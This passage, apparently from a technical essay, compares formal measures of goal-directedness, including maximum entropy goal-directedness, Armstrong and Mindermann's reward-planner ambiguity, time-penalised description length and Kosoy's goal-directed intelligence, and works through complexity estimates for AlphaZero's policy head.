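With $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and with a very large $\beta$ it nearly always chooses the best action. Each model player is the most random policy that does as well as it does, so it builds in no assumptions beyond a level of success. In longer tasks, the value of an action also includes what the player can expect to gain later. The score of a policy $\pi$, which MacDermott and colleagues call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

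$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. It measures how much better the most accurate model player predicts the policy's actions than a uniform guess does.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. Finding the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting model player has $\beta=\ln 2$, so it runs towards the cheese with probability $2/(2+\tfrac12)=0.8$. Its average log-probability for the mouse's actions is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2=-0.50$, compared with $\ln\tfrac12=-0.69$ for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. In the invented maze, a system that always takes the shortest route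 to the magenta balloon also gets the maximum score, $10\ln 4\approx 13.9$, for the goal of arriving within ten steps.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a model player with a large negative $\beta$ predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They note that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

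When a system's goal is unknown, the method takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region of a gridworld from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version. The score for the actual reward fell, because many policies do well on an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. The highest score over all utility functions stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and a reward for those squares alone predicted its behaviour well. The goal that best predicts a trained policy's behaviour may therefore be narrower than its training objective.

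### Same moves, same score

Suppose two systems walk through the invented maze. One searches a map before every step. The other is a network trained to copy the searcher's steps, and it runs once per step. If both take the same ten steps, the odds are 10,700 to 1 for both, and if they take the same steps every time, both score 13.9. The formulas include situations, actions and their probabilities, but not how a system arrives at an action. By either measure, a fast policy that behaves exactly like a search program is just as goal-directed.

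This follows from the definitions, so it isn't independent evidence that fast policies have goals. An observer could tell the two systems apart by timing their answers, but a slow answer isn't a sign of a goal.

Real fast policies make more mistakes than the searches that trained them, so they should score lower. A mouse that goes the wrong way once in twenty trials scores 0.49 instead of 0.69. AlphaZero's policy head would presumably score lower for the goal of winning for the same reason, but it wins far too often to score zero. The lack of a search would lower its score only by making it play worse.

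Neither measure models such mistakes very well. Orseau and colleagues treat all wrong moves as equally likely at every step. MacDermott and colleagues' measure more realistically makes worse mistakes rarer, but it doesn't account for how hard a move is to find. The chess network that Miłosz and colleagues tested missed long forced mates far more often than short ones. A model of a player that cares only about the result would predict that the network misses both equally often if the alternatives were equally bad.

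MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they differ in the first move and then spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest that studying a network's internal algorithm, or its response to interventions, might identify goals more reliably, but at the time they considered behavioural methods more practical.

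### Contrived rewards

A more basic difficulty is that every policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives a point for each action the policy takes and nothing for any other. MacDermott and colleagues face this problem because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions. They address it by restricting the utility function to chosen variables, such as the mouse's position or the cheese, and excluding actions.

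Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that another natural remedy, preferring simple explanations, doesn't work. They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the agent's skill and bias. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Many pairs fit, and some are absurd. The table below applies these pairs to the system that walked through the invented maze.

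| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: gives the observed policy for any reward | Zero for everything | It wants nothing and just takes these steps |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for others | It wants to take exactly these steps |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for others | It hates exactly these steps and always does what it hates |
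| The sensible planner, reversed | The sensible reward, reversed | It hates the magenta balloon and is perfectly bad at avoiding it |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the top three rows degenerate. To show that these are also simple, they start from the simplest pair that fits, whatever it is. A program that contains this pair can run the planner on the reward to get the policy $\pi$. A few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the degenerate pairs. If $K$ is description length and $c$ the length of those extra lines, then

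$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le K(\text{simplest pair})+c.$$

So no sensible pair can be simpler than a degenerate one by more than $c$, which is small in any reasonable programming language. The reversed pair is only two minus signs longer than the original.

They also argue that the sensible pair for a human being is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, since it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is in each situation. This argument is informal and doesn't apply to every machine. For a perfect chess player, the sensible pair is "search the whole game and play to win", which is about as simple as the degenerate pairs, so simplicity still can't identify the goal. An imperfect fast policy is closer to the human case, because an exact account of it as wanting to win has to specify which mates it misses.

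The result affects whether a system has a goal as well as which goal it has. The indifferent planner with a zero reward is effectively a device, since the reward doesn't affect what it does, and an observer can't rule it out on grounds of simplicity. The observer needs further assumptions about which goals are plausible or which planners are competent, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Both measures above make such assumptions. Orseau and colleagues allow four goals, one for each balloon, and planners whose only errors are random. MacDermott and colleagues exclude goals about actions and allow only their model players, though these include the reversed ones.

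Examining the algorithm behind a behaviour may sometimes help identify the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. Different algorithms produce the same call in these two cases. But inferring her goal from her algorithm requires knowing what its variables represent, and the variables in a brain or a trained network aren't labelled.

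### Short descriptions and computing time

Simplicity may still help show whether a policy is goal-directed, even if it can't single out the goal. Campolo (2020), in *Goals and short descriptions*, proposes that goal-directed policies have short descriptions compared with the size of their environment. If a maze allows four possible moves, a table with an arbitrary move for each square takes two bits per square, or two million bits for a million squares. The instruction "Take the shortest route to the exit" has the same length for a maze of any size. Campolo writes a trained policy as $\pi=RL(p(D))$, where $D$ is the data about the environment, $p$ is a procedure that assigns rewards and $RL$ is the training algorithm. If $p$ is short, the policy has a short description given $D$.

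The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of two programs that play noughts and crosses equally well, one by searching through the game and the other by looking up its moves in a table. The proposal began as a way to tell them apart. Shah distinguishes them by what they would do if the rules changed, but Campolo's criterion doesn't separate them on a fixed board. Most tables have no short description, but a table of the search program's moves does, because a short program can run the search and print the table. A fast policy that copies a search perfectly gets the same result as the search, as it does on the other behavioural measures.

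Shah replied that a short description isn't enough. A policy that always chooses the same action has an extremely short one, and he wouldn't call it goal-directed. Campolo agreed, because such a policy does nothing to make sure it can keep taking the action if something gets in its way. Another commenter suggested that a goal limited to the policy's own output might be too local to count, and Campolo thought locality was a useful distinction here.

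Comparing the goal with a mechanical description usually handles this case. If a system takes ten steps to the right along a corridor with all four balloons behind it, Orseau and colleagues' method favours a device over an agent by about 2,300 to 1, because the rule "keep going right" explains every step. But if a balloon happens to lie at the end of the corridor, the same ten steps favour an agent by 20 to 1, so coincidence can still mislead the observer.

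The comparison is less useful if a device can be any program, because a program that contains a planner and a goal then counts as a device. The mechanical description can therefore be longer than the goal by at most the length of a general planner, which is fixed whatever the behaviour. This is one reason to include computing time. Orseau and colleagues note that the limit becomes much weaker if devices are also penalised for running time, because a program that plans by search may be short but slow. They add that almost everything might then look like an agent, since their scheme does not penalise agents for time spent planning, and suggest doubling the number of bits counted for a goal to compensate. Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence includes computing time for a related reason, to ensure that acting on the goal takes real computation.

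Penalizing running time doesn't eliminate the contrived pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann considered two measures that do this, one that adds the running time to the description length and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. The indifferent planner with a zero reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself, so it remains among the pairs with the lowest totals under both measures.

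Counting computation time as well as length can change which description of a trained network is simplest. A commenter on *Goals and short descriptions* imagined a chess program with 100 bytes of code to recognise checkmate, 50,000 bytes of code to train a network by self-play, and a finished network of a billion bytes. Measured by length alone, the resulting player has a complexity of at most about 50,000 bytes, because a program can spend a year training the network and then run it without the year being counted. If the year is counted, the billion bytes may be the simpler description, since the finished network needs only one pass to choose a move.

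## Description measures that charge for computing time

A short self-play program and the large network it trains can both describe the same chess player. Which description is simpler depends on how a measure converts computing time into bits. The conversion also affects whether the simplest description mentions a goal, because the code of a program that searches for a win specifies winning, while a list of network weights does not.

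### Adding time to length

Description length in its strictest form is Kolmogorov complexity,

$$K(x)=\min_p\{|p| : U(p)=x\},$$

where $x$ is a string of bits, $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, and $|p|$ is the length in bits of a program that prints $x$ and stops. Switching to another programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, whatever the string. Running time costs nothing, so a program that takes a billion years is as good as one of the same length that takes a second.

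Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this measure gives an odd result for AlphaZero. The rules of the game and the training algorithm are both short, and running the algorithm on the rules produces the weights. By this measure, the weights contain almost no information, although they take up megabytes and nobody could have written them down before training.

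The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{|p|+\log t(p,x)\}.$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$, and logarithms are to base 2, so doubling a program's running time adds one bit to its total. Counting time also makes the measure computable, unlike $K$. Once we have found a program with a total of 100 bits, we can ignore every program longer than 100 bits and stop any other after $2^{100}$ steps.

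Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior turns a similar trade-off into probabilities. A prior says how likely each possible string is before anyone has seen data. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor it equals

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum runs over all programs that print $x$. Doubling a program's running time halves its contribution. Length counts twice because of how Schmidhuber built the prior. In phase $i$ of his procedure, a computer runs every program of up to $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, and later phases carry less weight. A longer program therefore loses once for its length and again because it gets less time and finishes in a later phase. Filan and colleagues also define a variant with $2^{-|p|}$ in place of $2^{-2|p|}$, in which each program's contribution is 2 to the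 power of minus its cost under Levin's measure.

### Why a logarithm

Suppose a program has to print the combination of a safe, which is $n$ bits long. It can contain the combination, at a cost of $n$ bits. Or it can contain a test for the right combination and try all $2^n$ possibilities. If each trial takes $k$ steps, the search takes up to $k\,2^n$ steps, and the charge for them is

$$\log(k\,2^n)=n+\log k .$$

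Searching for $n$ bits therefore adds about as much to the measure as writing them down. If the combination has 40 bits and each trial takes 1,000 steps, the measure is 50 bits plus the length of the test. If time were not counted, it would be only the length of the test. If each step added one bit, it would be about $10^{15}$ bits.

The same exchange rate appears in a theorem about general problem solvers. Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed that a single program can solve problems by trying out all possible solution methods, giving shorter ones more time. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the bound as

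$$T_U(x)\le 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A(x),$$

where $T_A(x)$ is the time that the best method $A$ takes on problem $x$ and $\ell(A)$ is the length of its description. Taking logarithms gives $\log T_U\le \ell(A)+\log T_A$, and the right-hand side is the cost of $A$ under Levin's measure. That cost is thus roughly the logarithm of the time it takes to solve the problem without knowing $A$ in advance.

Achille and Soatto treat learning as a way to amortize this search. In their analysis, training can speed up the search by a factor of at most 2^n, where n is the number of bits that the training data and the solution share. Someone who knows 30 bits of the safe's 40-bit combination has about a thousand combinations left to try.

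### Three descriptions of one policy

AlphaZero's policy head can serve as an example for comparing these measures numerically. The task is to reproduce the move it gives the highest probability in each of a billion given chess positions. The figures below are estimates, and some are only guesses at an order of magnitude.

One description lists the weights. The network has 27.6 million parameters, and nearly all of them affect the policy head. At 16 bits each, they take $4.4\times10^8$ bits, or 55 megabytes, and the code that runs the network adds little. The network applies most of its weights at each of the board's 64 squares, with one multiplication and one addition each time, so one evaluation takes about $27.6\text{ million}\times 64\times 2$, or 3.5 billion, operations.

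Another description states the rules, the goal of winning and a search program, and searches at every move. The program can't be AlphaZero's own search, because that uses the network, and the description would then have to include the weights. A plain search program might take $10^5$ bits and $10^{11}$ operations per move. It won't always choose the same move as the network, so the description needs extra bits to correct it. Statisticians call this a two-part code:

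$$L(x)=\min_H\,[\,L(H)-\log P(x\mid H)\,],$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the model $H$ and $-\log P(x\mid H)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the data once the model is known. Suppose the search and the network agree half the time. (In Hex, Anthony and colleagues' networks predicted the favourite move of their own search about that often.) Recording whether they agree takes one bit per position. When they disagree, picking out one of the 29 other legal moves takes another 4.9 bits. The average is 3.4 bits per position, or 3.4 billion bits in total.

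The remaining description consists of the rules and a program that trains the network once and then uses it. A million bits should be enough for the code. Silver and colleagues report that 5,000 processors generated games for nine hours, at 40 milliseconds per search. If each processor ran one search at a time, they completed about 4 billion searches, or 92 for each of the 44 million games. At 800 network evaluations per search and 3.5 billion operations per evaluation, the training time is about $10^{22}$ operations, which has a base-2 logarithm of about 73.

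| Description | Length in bits | Operations for a billion moves | Logarithm of operations | Total at $10^{-14}$ bits per operation | Total at $10^{-13}$ bits per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | $4.4\times10^{8}$ | $3.5\times10^{18}$ | 62 | $4.4\times10^{8}$ | $4.4\times10^{8}$ |
| Search with corrections | $3.4\times10^{9}$ | $10^{20}$ | 66 | $3.4\times10^{9}$ | $3.4\times10^{9}$ |
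| Training program | $10^{6}$ | $10^{22}$ | 73 | $10^{8}$ | $10^{9}$ |

With a logarithmic penalty for computing time, the training program has by far the lowest total, at about a million bits compared with 440 million for the weights. Their time penalties differ by only 11 bits. Retraining the network from scratch before each of the billion moves would add only 30 bits more. Schmidhuber's prior gives the same ranking because it counts length twice, which puts the weights even further behind.

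As a string gets longer, programs whose running time grows faster than that of the best ones stop contributing to Schmidhuber's prior. Schmidhuber proved this, and Filan and colleagues proved it for their variant. Neither result excludes the training program, because training happens only once. After that, its running time grows with the number of moves at the same rate as that of a program that lists the weights.

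A linear charge, with a fixed price $\lambda$ in bits per operation, can reverse the result. Both the weights and the training program end up running the same network, so the cost of running it cancels out. The weights are cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{4.4\times10^{8}-10^{6}}{10^{22}}\approx 4\times10^{-14}.$$

This threshold is very low. Downloading the weights at 100 megabits per second takes 4.4 seconds. In that time, one of AlphaZero's processors, at the rate estimated above, performs about $2.7\times10^{14}$ operations. A measure that counted a second of computing the same as a second of downloading would add about $1.6\times10^{-6}$ bits per operation, some 40 million times the threshold.

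Finzi and colleagues account for computing time in a third way, with a hard limit on running time. They look for the shortest total description among programs that finish within a time $T$. For the policy head, a limit just above $10^{22}$ operations allows the training program with no penalty for its running time, while a limit of $10^{21}$ excludes it and leaves the weights as the shortest description.

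The search description is the only one of the three that uses the goal to choose each move, and it doesn't have the lowest total in bits under any of these charges. The main reason is that the search plays different moves from the policy being described, and correcting them adds 3.4 bits per move. Running time matters much less, since at $10^{-13}$ bits per operation each search adds a hundredth of a bit. The time charge would exceed the corrections only above about $3\times10^{-11}$ bits per operation.

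Which description is shortest also depends on the number of moves. For a small sample, a plain list of the moves is shorter than any program. The search program becomes shorter than the list after about 70,000 positions, or some 700 games, and the training program becomes shorter than the search program after about 260,000 positions. The weights become shorter than the search with corrections only at around 130 million positions. The shortest description of the policy head would therefore be a search for a win for an observer with 1,000 games, but the training program for one with 10,000.

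### How far the estimates can be wrong

With a logarithmic charge, the operation count hardly affects the result. Epoch AI lists only $1.1\times10^{20}$ operations for AlphaZero's training, probably because it leaves out the self-play games. That figure would lower the charge from 73 bits to 67. If every operation took a million steps on the computer that defines the measure, the charge would rise by 20 bits. With a linear charge, however, Epoch AI's figure would raise the threshold a hundredfold, to about $4\times10^{-12}$.

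The logarithmic time penalty favours training so strongly because it treats one bit of description as equal to a doubling of computing time, which is the rate for blind search. A program that tries combinations one after another can find a secret of at most 73 bits in $10^{22}$ operations. AlphaZero's training set 440 million bits of weights in the same number of operations, because each update uses the errors in the network's output to work out how to change all the weights at once. The equivalence between searching for bits and writing them down doesn't hold for methods this efficient.

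The figure of 16 bits per weight may be too high. According to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), a trained network's weights can be stored at 4 bits or fewer each with little loss. At 4 bits per weight, AlphaZero's weights would take $1.1\times10^8$ bits and the threshold would fall to about $10^{-14}$.

Qiu and colleagues' own method compresses language models much further, to about one bit per parameter when the developer has balanced model size against training data. A student network proposes examples for its own training, and a stronger teacher accepts some of them so that the accepted examples look like the teacher's output. The code records only which proposals the teacher accepted. If $Q_i$ is the teacher's distribution at step $i$ and $P_i$ the student's, the length is approximately

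$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\Vert\,P_i),$$

so the code needs bits only where the two disagree. To recover the student, a program has to repeat the student's training with the recorded choices.

This is a compromise between listing the weights and running the whole training program. If a similar code worked for AlphaZero at one bit per parameter, it would take about $3\times10^7$ bits, and the program would repeat the network updates but not the self-play. Silver and colleagues made 700,000 updates with 4,096 positions each, which comes to about $3\times10^{19}$ operations if an update takes the equivalent of three evaluations per position. With a linear charge for computing time, this description would have the lowest total when the charge is between about $3\times10^{-15}$ and $10^{-11}$ bits per operation. The threshold of $4\times10^{-14}$ therefore applies only to the descriptions in the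 table. As the charge rises, the best description probably changes gradually, with more of the network written down and less recomputed.

The training program may not reproduce the same network. In the original run, thousands of processors produced games while others updated the network, so the outcome probably depended on small differences in timing. Recording just ten bits about the timing of each of the 44 million games would take $4.4\times10^8$ bits, as much as the weights. A rerun with a fixed schedule and fixed random numbers would not need this record, but it would produce a different network of similar strength. The million-bit figure is therefore safe for a policy of this kind but uncertain for the exact policy.

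The shortness of the training description also depends on self-play, which needs no outside data. Ruoss and colleagues trained their distilled chess network on positions from 10 million human games, and a program that repeated their training would have to contain those games. At 4.9 bits per move, the games' 530 million positions take about 2.6 billion bits. The network's 270 million weights take 4.3 billion bits at 16 bits each, or 1.1 billion at 4 bits each. For that network, the training description may not be shorter than the weights, even before counting computing time.

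### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a measure that uses computing time differently. In her framework, a policy maps the history of actions and observations to probabilities over actions. A utility function $U$ adds up rewards, giving later ones less weight. A prior $\zeta$ represents beliefs about how the environment responds to actions.

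Contrived beliefs can make any policy optimal, just as contrived rewards can. For example, any policy is optimal for an agent that believes doing anything else leads to disaster. Kosoy responds by comparing the description complexity of the policy with that of the goal and the beliefs.

To measure the resources a policy requires, she represents it as a circuit $R$ of logic gates with a memory. At each step, the circuit takes in the latest observation and its memory state, and outputs an action and a new memory state. A program $P$ prints the circuit. This gives five resources to measure.

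| Resource | Definition | Counterpart for a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Length of $P$ | Length of the training code, or of a list of weights |
| Computation time | Number of gates in $R$ | Work needed for each decision |
| Computation space | The larger of the depth of $R$ and the logarithm of the number of memory states | Number of successive operations, or size of the memory |
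| Precomputation time | Time that $P$ takes to run | Training time |
| Precomputation space | Memory that $P$ needs | Memory used in training |

The total cost of a policy is a weighted sum of these, for the cheapest program that produces it:

$$C(\pi)=\min_P\big[\,|P|+a\log(\text{gates})+b\,(\text{space})+c\log(\text{precomputation time})+d\,(\text{precomputation space})\,\big].$$

The coefficients $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ can be any nonnegative numbers. Kosoy takes logarithms of the two times so that searching through all $n$-bit strings adds about as much to the measure as writing down $n$ bits. Precomputation has its own coefficient, so the measure can ignore training time, count it lightly, or count it as much as the time spent choosing a move. The description measure $C(U)$ of a utility function has the same form. A general prior $\zeta_0$ weights each environment by 2 to the power of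 minus its description measure.

A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$, for a positive $g$, if there are a prior $\zeta$ and a utility function $U$ such that every policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]\;\Longrightarrow\; C(\pi')\ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\Vert\zeta)+C(U)+g .$$

The left-hand side selects the policies that do at least as well as $\pi$ on $U$, given the beliefs $\zeta$. The right-hand side requires the complexity of each of these policies to exceed the combined complexity of the goal and the beliefs by at least $g$ bits. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ adds bits for beliefs that differ from the general prior. A large $g$ thus means that the goal is simple but any policy that achieves it as well as $\pi$ is complex.

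Contrived rewards score badly. If $U$ rewards exactly the moves that $\pi$ makes, a program for $U$ has to contain $\pi$, so $C(U)$ is about as large as $C(\pi)$ and $g$ is close to zero. A reader objected that every policy has a contrived reward that can be turned back into the policy with little extra code, so the policy can never be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy agreed for contrived rewards, but replied that the policy can be far more complex than other rewards, which is why the measure gives those rewards higher scores. The zero reward from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also scores badly, because every policy achieves it equally well, including one that always makes the same move and whose $C$ is close to zero.

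The penalty on beliefs seems weaker than intended. Suppose $\zeta$ gives 99.9% probability to an environment that punishes any departure from $\pi$, and 0.1% to the general prior $\zeta_0$. Then $\zeta$ gives every environment at least a thousandth of its probability under $\zeta_0$, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\Vert\zeta)$ is at most $\log 1000$, or about 10 bits, however complicated the punishing environment is. A policy that did as well as $\pi$ would have to copy it closely until discounting made later rewards unimportant, so even an arbitrary table of moves could get a high score. Swapping the two priors in the divergence would penalize the contrived environment, but would also allow beliefs that rule out everything else. The problem doesn't arise if the beliefs are fixed in advance, as in the chess calculation below.

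### Why the time charge raises the score

Penalizing computing time in the three-way comparison of AlphaZero's policy head increases the measured complexity of the search description, which is the one that includes the goal. In Kosoy's measure, the same penalty increases the complexity of the policies relative to that of the goal, so $g$ can rise.

To see this, fix $\zeta$ and $U$ and set every price except $a$ to zero. Let the cheapest policy that does at least as well as $\pi$ have length $\ell'$ and $r'$ gates, and let the program for $U$ have length $u$ and $r_U$ gates. The highest $g$ that this goal allows is

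$$g=(\ell'-u)+a\,(\log r'-\log r_U)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\Vert\zeta).$$

If the divergence stays the same, raising $a$ by one raises $g$ by $\log(r'/r_U)$. This is positive whenever doing well takes more computing than checking how well one has done. In chess, checking whether a position is checkmate might take 10,000 gates, and a search strong enough to match the policy head might take $10^{11}$. Each unit of $a$ then adds about 23 bits to $g$. As $a$ rises, a different policy may become the one with the lowest description measure, but $g$ keeps rising as long as that policy also needs more gates than the check.

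Without a penalty for computing time, a planning program could keep $g$ low, since a general planner adds only a fixed length to the descriptions of $U$ and $\zeta$. With a penalty, the time spent planning counts too. If games last 80 half-moves with 30 legal moves at each, there are $30^{80}$ lines of play, and the penalty for trying them all is at least 393 bits at $a=1$. The penalty therefore makes a high $g$ possible but doesn't guarantee it. A program that tries every line has a short description, and if $\zeta$ is also simple, that length plus the time penalty puts an upper limit on $g$ for any chess policy.

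The two calculations also differ in what a rival program has to do. To describe the policy head's moves, a search program has to reproduce them, and correcting it for a billion positions takes 3.4 billion bits. In Kosoy's inequality, it only has to play as well as the policy head, so it needs no corrections. If a plain search program of $10^5$ bits can do that, the lowest bit count among rivals falls from a million, for the training program, to about 100,000. The 440 million bits in the weights therefore don't count as evidence of a goal, because programs with far lower bit counts can play equally well.

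Training still adds many bits to a program's total if the measure counts memory. The training program has to hold all the weights in memory, which takes at least $4.4\times10^8$ bits. The formula doesn't take the logarithm of space, so at $d=1$ training adds as many bits as writing the weights down. To have the same effect through precomputation time alone, $c$ would have to be about 10 million. The added bits raise the policy head's score only if no search program with a low total plays as well.

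Where a description measure applies a time penalty matters more than whether it has one. In Orseau and colleagues' scheme, for example, penalizing only device descriptions would favour agent descriptions. A penalty on everything a description has to compute can favour describing a policy by its weights over describing it as a search for a win. A time penalty on the policies that match a given performance raises the score of a goal that is hard to achieve. These effects do not settle whether either measure classifies fast policies correctly.

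The scores are hard to determine. Any working program gives an upper limit on $C(\pi')$, but a lower limit on $g$ requires showing that no policy with a lower $C$ does as well, and nobody has a general method for that. Changing the programming language can also change description length by up to a constant, so the concept, as Kosoy notes, is precise only in the limit as complexity grows without bound. In chess, a modest time charge adds a few hundred bits, which could disappear with a change of language.

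### The correction and the conjectures

Kosoy originally argued that the definition needed computing costs to have any content, since the optimal policy for $U$ and $\zeta$ is never much more complex than the two together. She later corrected this. An unbounded version works with no charge for time or memory at all. It replaces $C$ with Kolmogorov complexity $K$, and $\zeta_0$ with Solomonoff's prior, which gives weight to every computable environment according to the length of its program:

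$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]\;\Longrightarrow\; K(\pi')\ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\Vert\zeta)+K(U)+g .$$

The original argument fails here because Solomonoff's prior isn't computable, even though every environment in it is. A policy that is optimal for such a prior may have no program, in which case it has no short description. The belief charge can still be zero, if $\zeta = \zeta_0$.

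Kosoy calls a policy perfectly goal-directed if $g$ is infinite, meaning that nothing describable does as well. In the unbounded version, such a policy must be uncomputable. No trained network can qualify under either version, because the network is one of the policies in the comparison, and its description length and running time are finite. For a real policy, goal-directedness is therefore a matter of degree. In the unbounded version, a chess policy's score can't exceed the length of a program that plays as well, minus the description lengths of the goal and the beliefs. Counting computing time isn't necessary for a meaningful measure, but it lets a short program's long planning time add to the score.

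Much of what would make the measure useful remains unproved. Kosoy conjectures that chance is unlikely to produce intelligence. Formally, the average $g$ of deterministic policies drawn at random should be at most proportional to the complexity of the single randomized policy that behaves like the whole mixture. The punishing environment example suggests that the conjecture can't hold for the definition as written, since random tables of moves have a very simple source and could still score highly.

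Kosoy also conjectures that a sufficiently intelligent policy has a well-defined goal and beliefs. By this she means that if another goal and set of beliefs also fit the policy, acting well on them would achieve the original goal almost as well. This conjecture matters most for inferring goals from behaviour, because it would limit how much it matters that many rewards fit the same policy. She has since said that her formal statement of it is probably false, although another version might hold. She also believes, but has not published a proof, that raising the penalties on computing time can lower a policy's score by at most a constant. If so, the chess calculation would extend to the whole measure. How hard it is to compute $g$ for a given policy is an open problem, and nobody has computed it for a trained network.

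## Whether a charge for time wrongly denies fast policies goals

One could argue from the estimates for AlphaZero's policy head that a fast policy has no goals. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but its parts come from the measures above.

1. The aim of winning explains the policy's moves well.
2. A system has a goal only if the goal appears in the cheapest description of its behaviour.
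3. If computing time adds to the cost, the cheapest description of the policy is its list of weights, which mentions no goal.

Therefore the policy has no goal.

The conclusion depends only on the last two claims. The first, that winning explains the moves, makes the conclusion look mistaken, because a measure that leaves out a good explanation seems incomplete. All three claims are open to doubt.

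### The price of an operation

With a logarithmic charge, the training program is far cheaper than the weights, and its code contains the rule for winning a game.

With a fixed price per operation, the weights become cheaper than the training program at about $4\times10^{-14}$ bits. But if the price keeps rising, it eventually counts against the weights as well. Running the network for a billion moves takes $3.5\times10^{18}$ operations, while a plain list of those moves takes 4.9 billion bits and hardly any computing. The list is cheaper than the weights when

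$$\lambda>\frac{4.9\times10^{9}-4.4\times10^{8}}{3.5\times10^{18}}\approx1.3\times10^{-9}.$$

This calculation is new and as rough as the estimates behind it. It suggests that the weights have the lowest total only if the charge for time is between about $4\times10^{-14}$ and $10^{-9}$ bits per operation, and a code that repeats part of the training may have a lower total in some of that range. Nobody has given an independent reason for choosing a charge in that range. Counting a second of computing the same as a second of downloading gives a charge about a thousand times too high, and the list then has the lowest total.

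The result also depends on how often the measure counts training. If it scores each decision separately and counts the whole training run each time, a billion moves take $10^{31}$ operations. The weights then score better than the training program at any charge above about $4\times10^{-23}$ bits per operation, so the measure almost automatically denies that the policy has goals. It is hard to see why anyone should count this way, since nobody retrains a network before each move and the point of amortization is to avoid doing so.

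The description "it searches for a win" fails even without a charge for time, because its corrections alone make it longer than the weights. A charge for time can rule out the training program, which uses the rule for winning only before the policy makes its first move.

### A network trained on random moves

A defender of fast policies might therefore count the training program and say that a policy has a goal if a short description of its training mentions one. But a short training description isn't enough, as a new example shows. A small program uses a pseudo-random number generator to assign an arbitrary legal move to each of 10 million chess positions, then trains a network of AlphaZero's size to copy those moves. The assigned moves amount to about 49 million bits, less than two bits per weight, so the network could plausibly memorise most of them.

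The complete training description might take a million bits or fewer, compared with 440 million for the weights. It includes an objective, to match the assigned moves. But the network would lose nearly every game, and no goal defined by a result on the board would predict its moves better than chance.

The defender can reply that the description has to mention an outcome in the game. This excludes the copier, but mainly because of the required mention, not because the description has to be short. The mention also has to affect what the code produces, since a programmer could add an unused line about checkmate to the copier's code. AlphaZero's code meets this requirement, because reversing its rule for winning would produce a very different network.

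A short training description isn't necessary for having a goal either. A description of how Ruoss and colleagues trained their distilled network has to include millions of human games, but the network plays to win at least as convincingly as AlphaZero's policy head.

### Identical moves

The claim that a goal must appear in the description with the lowest charge has a more basic problem if the description is of behaviour. A network that copies a search program perfectly produces the same moves, so the two share a description and, as with the behavioural scores, get the same result. Both have the goal if that description mentions winning, and neither does if it is a list of weights.

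So anyone who uses the argument to deny goals to a perfect distilled copy also has to deny them to the search program, which has the goal written in its code. This objection follows from the definitions, though the works on description length discussed above don't state it in this form.

A high enough charge for time does have this effect on a search program. In the chess estimates, at any charge above about $5\times10^{-11}$ bits per operation, a list of the plain search program's moves takes fewer bits, counting the charge, than the program that chose them. At lower charges, the search program can still be the description of its own moves that takes the fewest bits, while the weights are the description that takes the fewest for the policy head's moves. But this difference arises because the two systems play different moves, and it would disappear if the network were a perfect copy, even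 though all its training would still have happened beforehand.

One response is to describe the program each system actually runs, regardless of the charge. The search program has a line of code about winning, and the network doesn't. This position is coherent, but it is about programs rather than behaviour, and it makes the charge for time unnecessary, because the two programs differ in the same way without it. The lack of a readable line of code also isn't enough to show that the network contains no goal. Someone would first have to work out what the network computes.

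Judging by behaviour alone also has a drawback, because a table that listed the same moves as the search program would get the same verdict. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about intelligence with an imagined machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Anyone who finds it absurd that a table could want to win has a reason to reject purely behavioural measures, with or without a charge for time.

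### Lookup tables for everything

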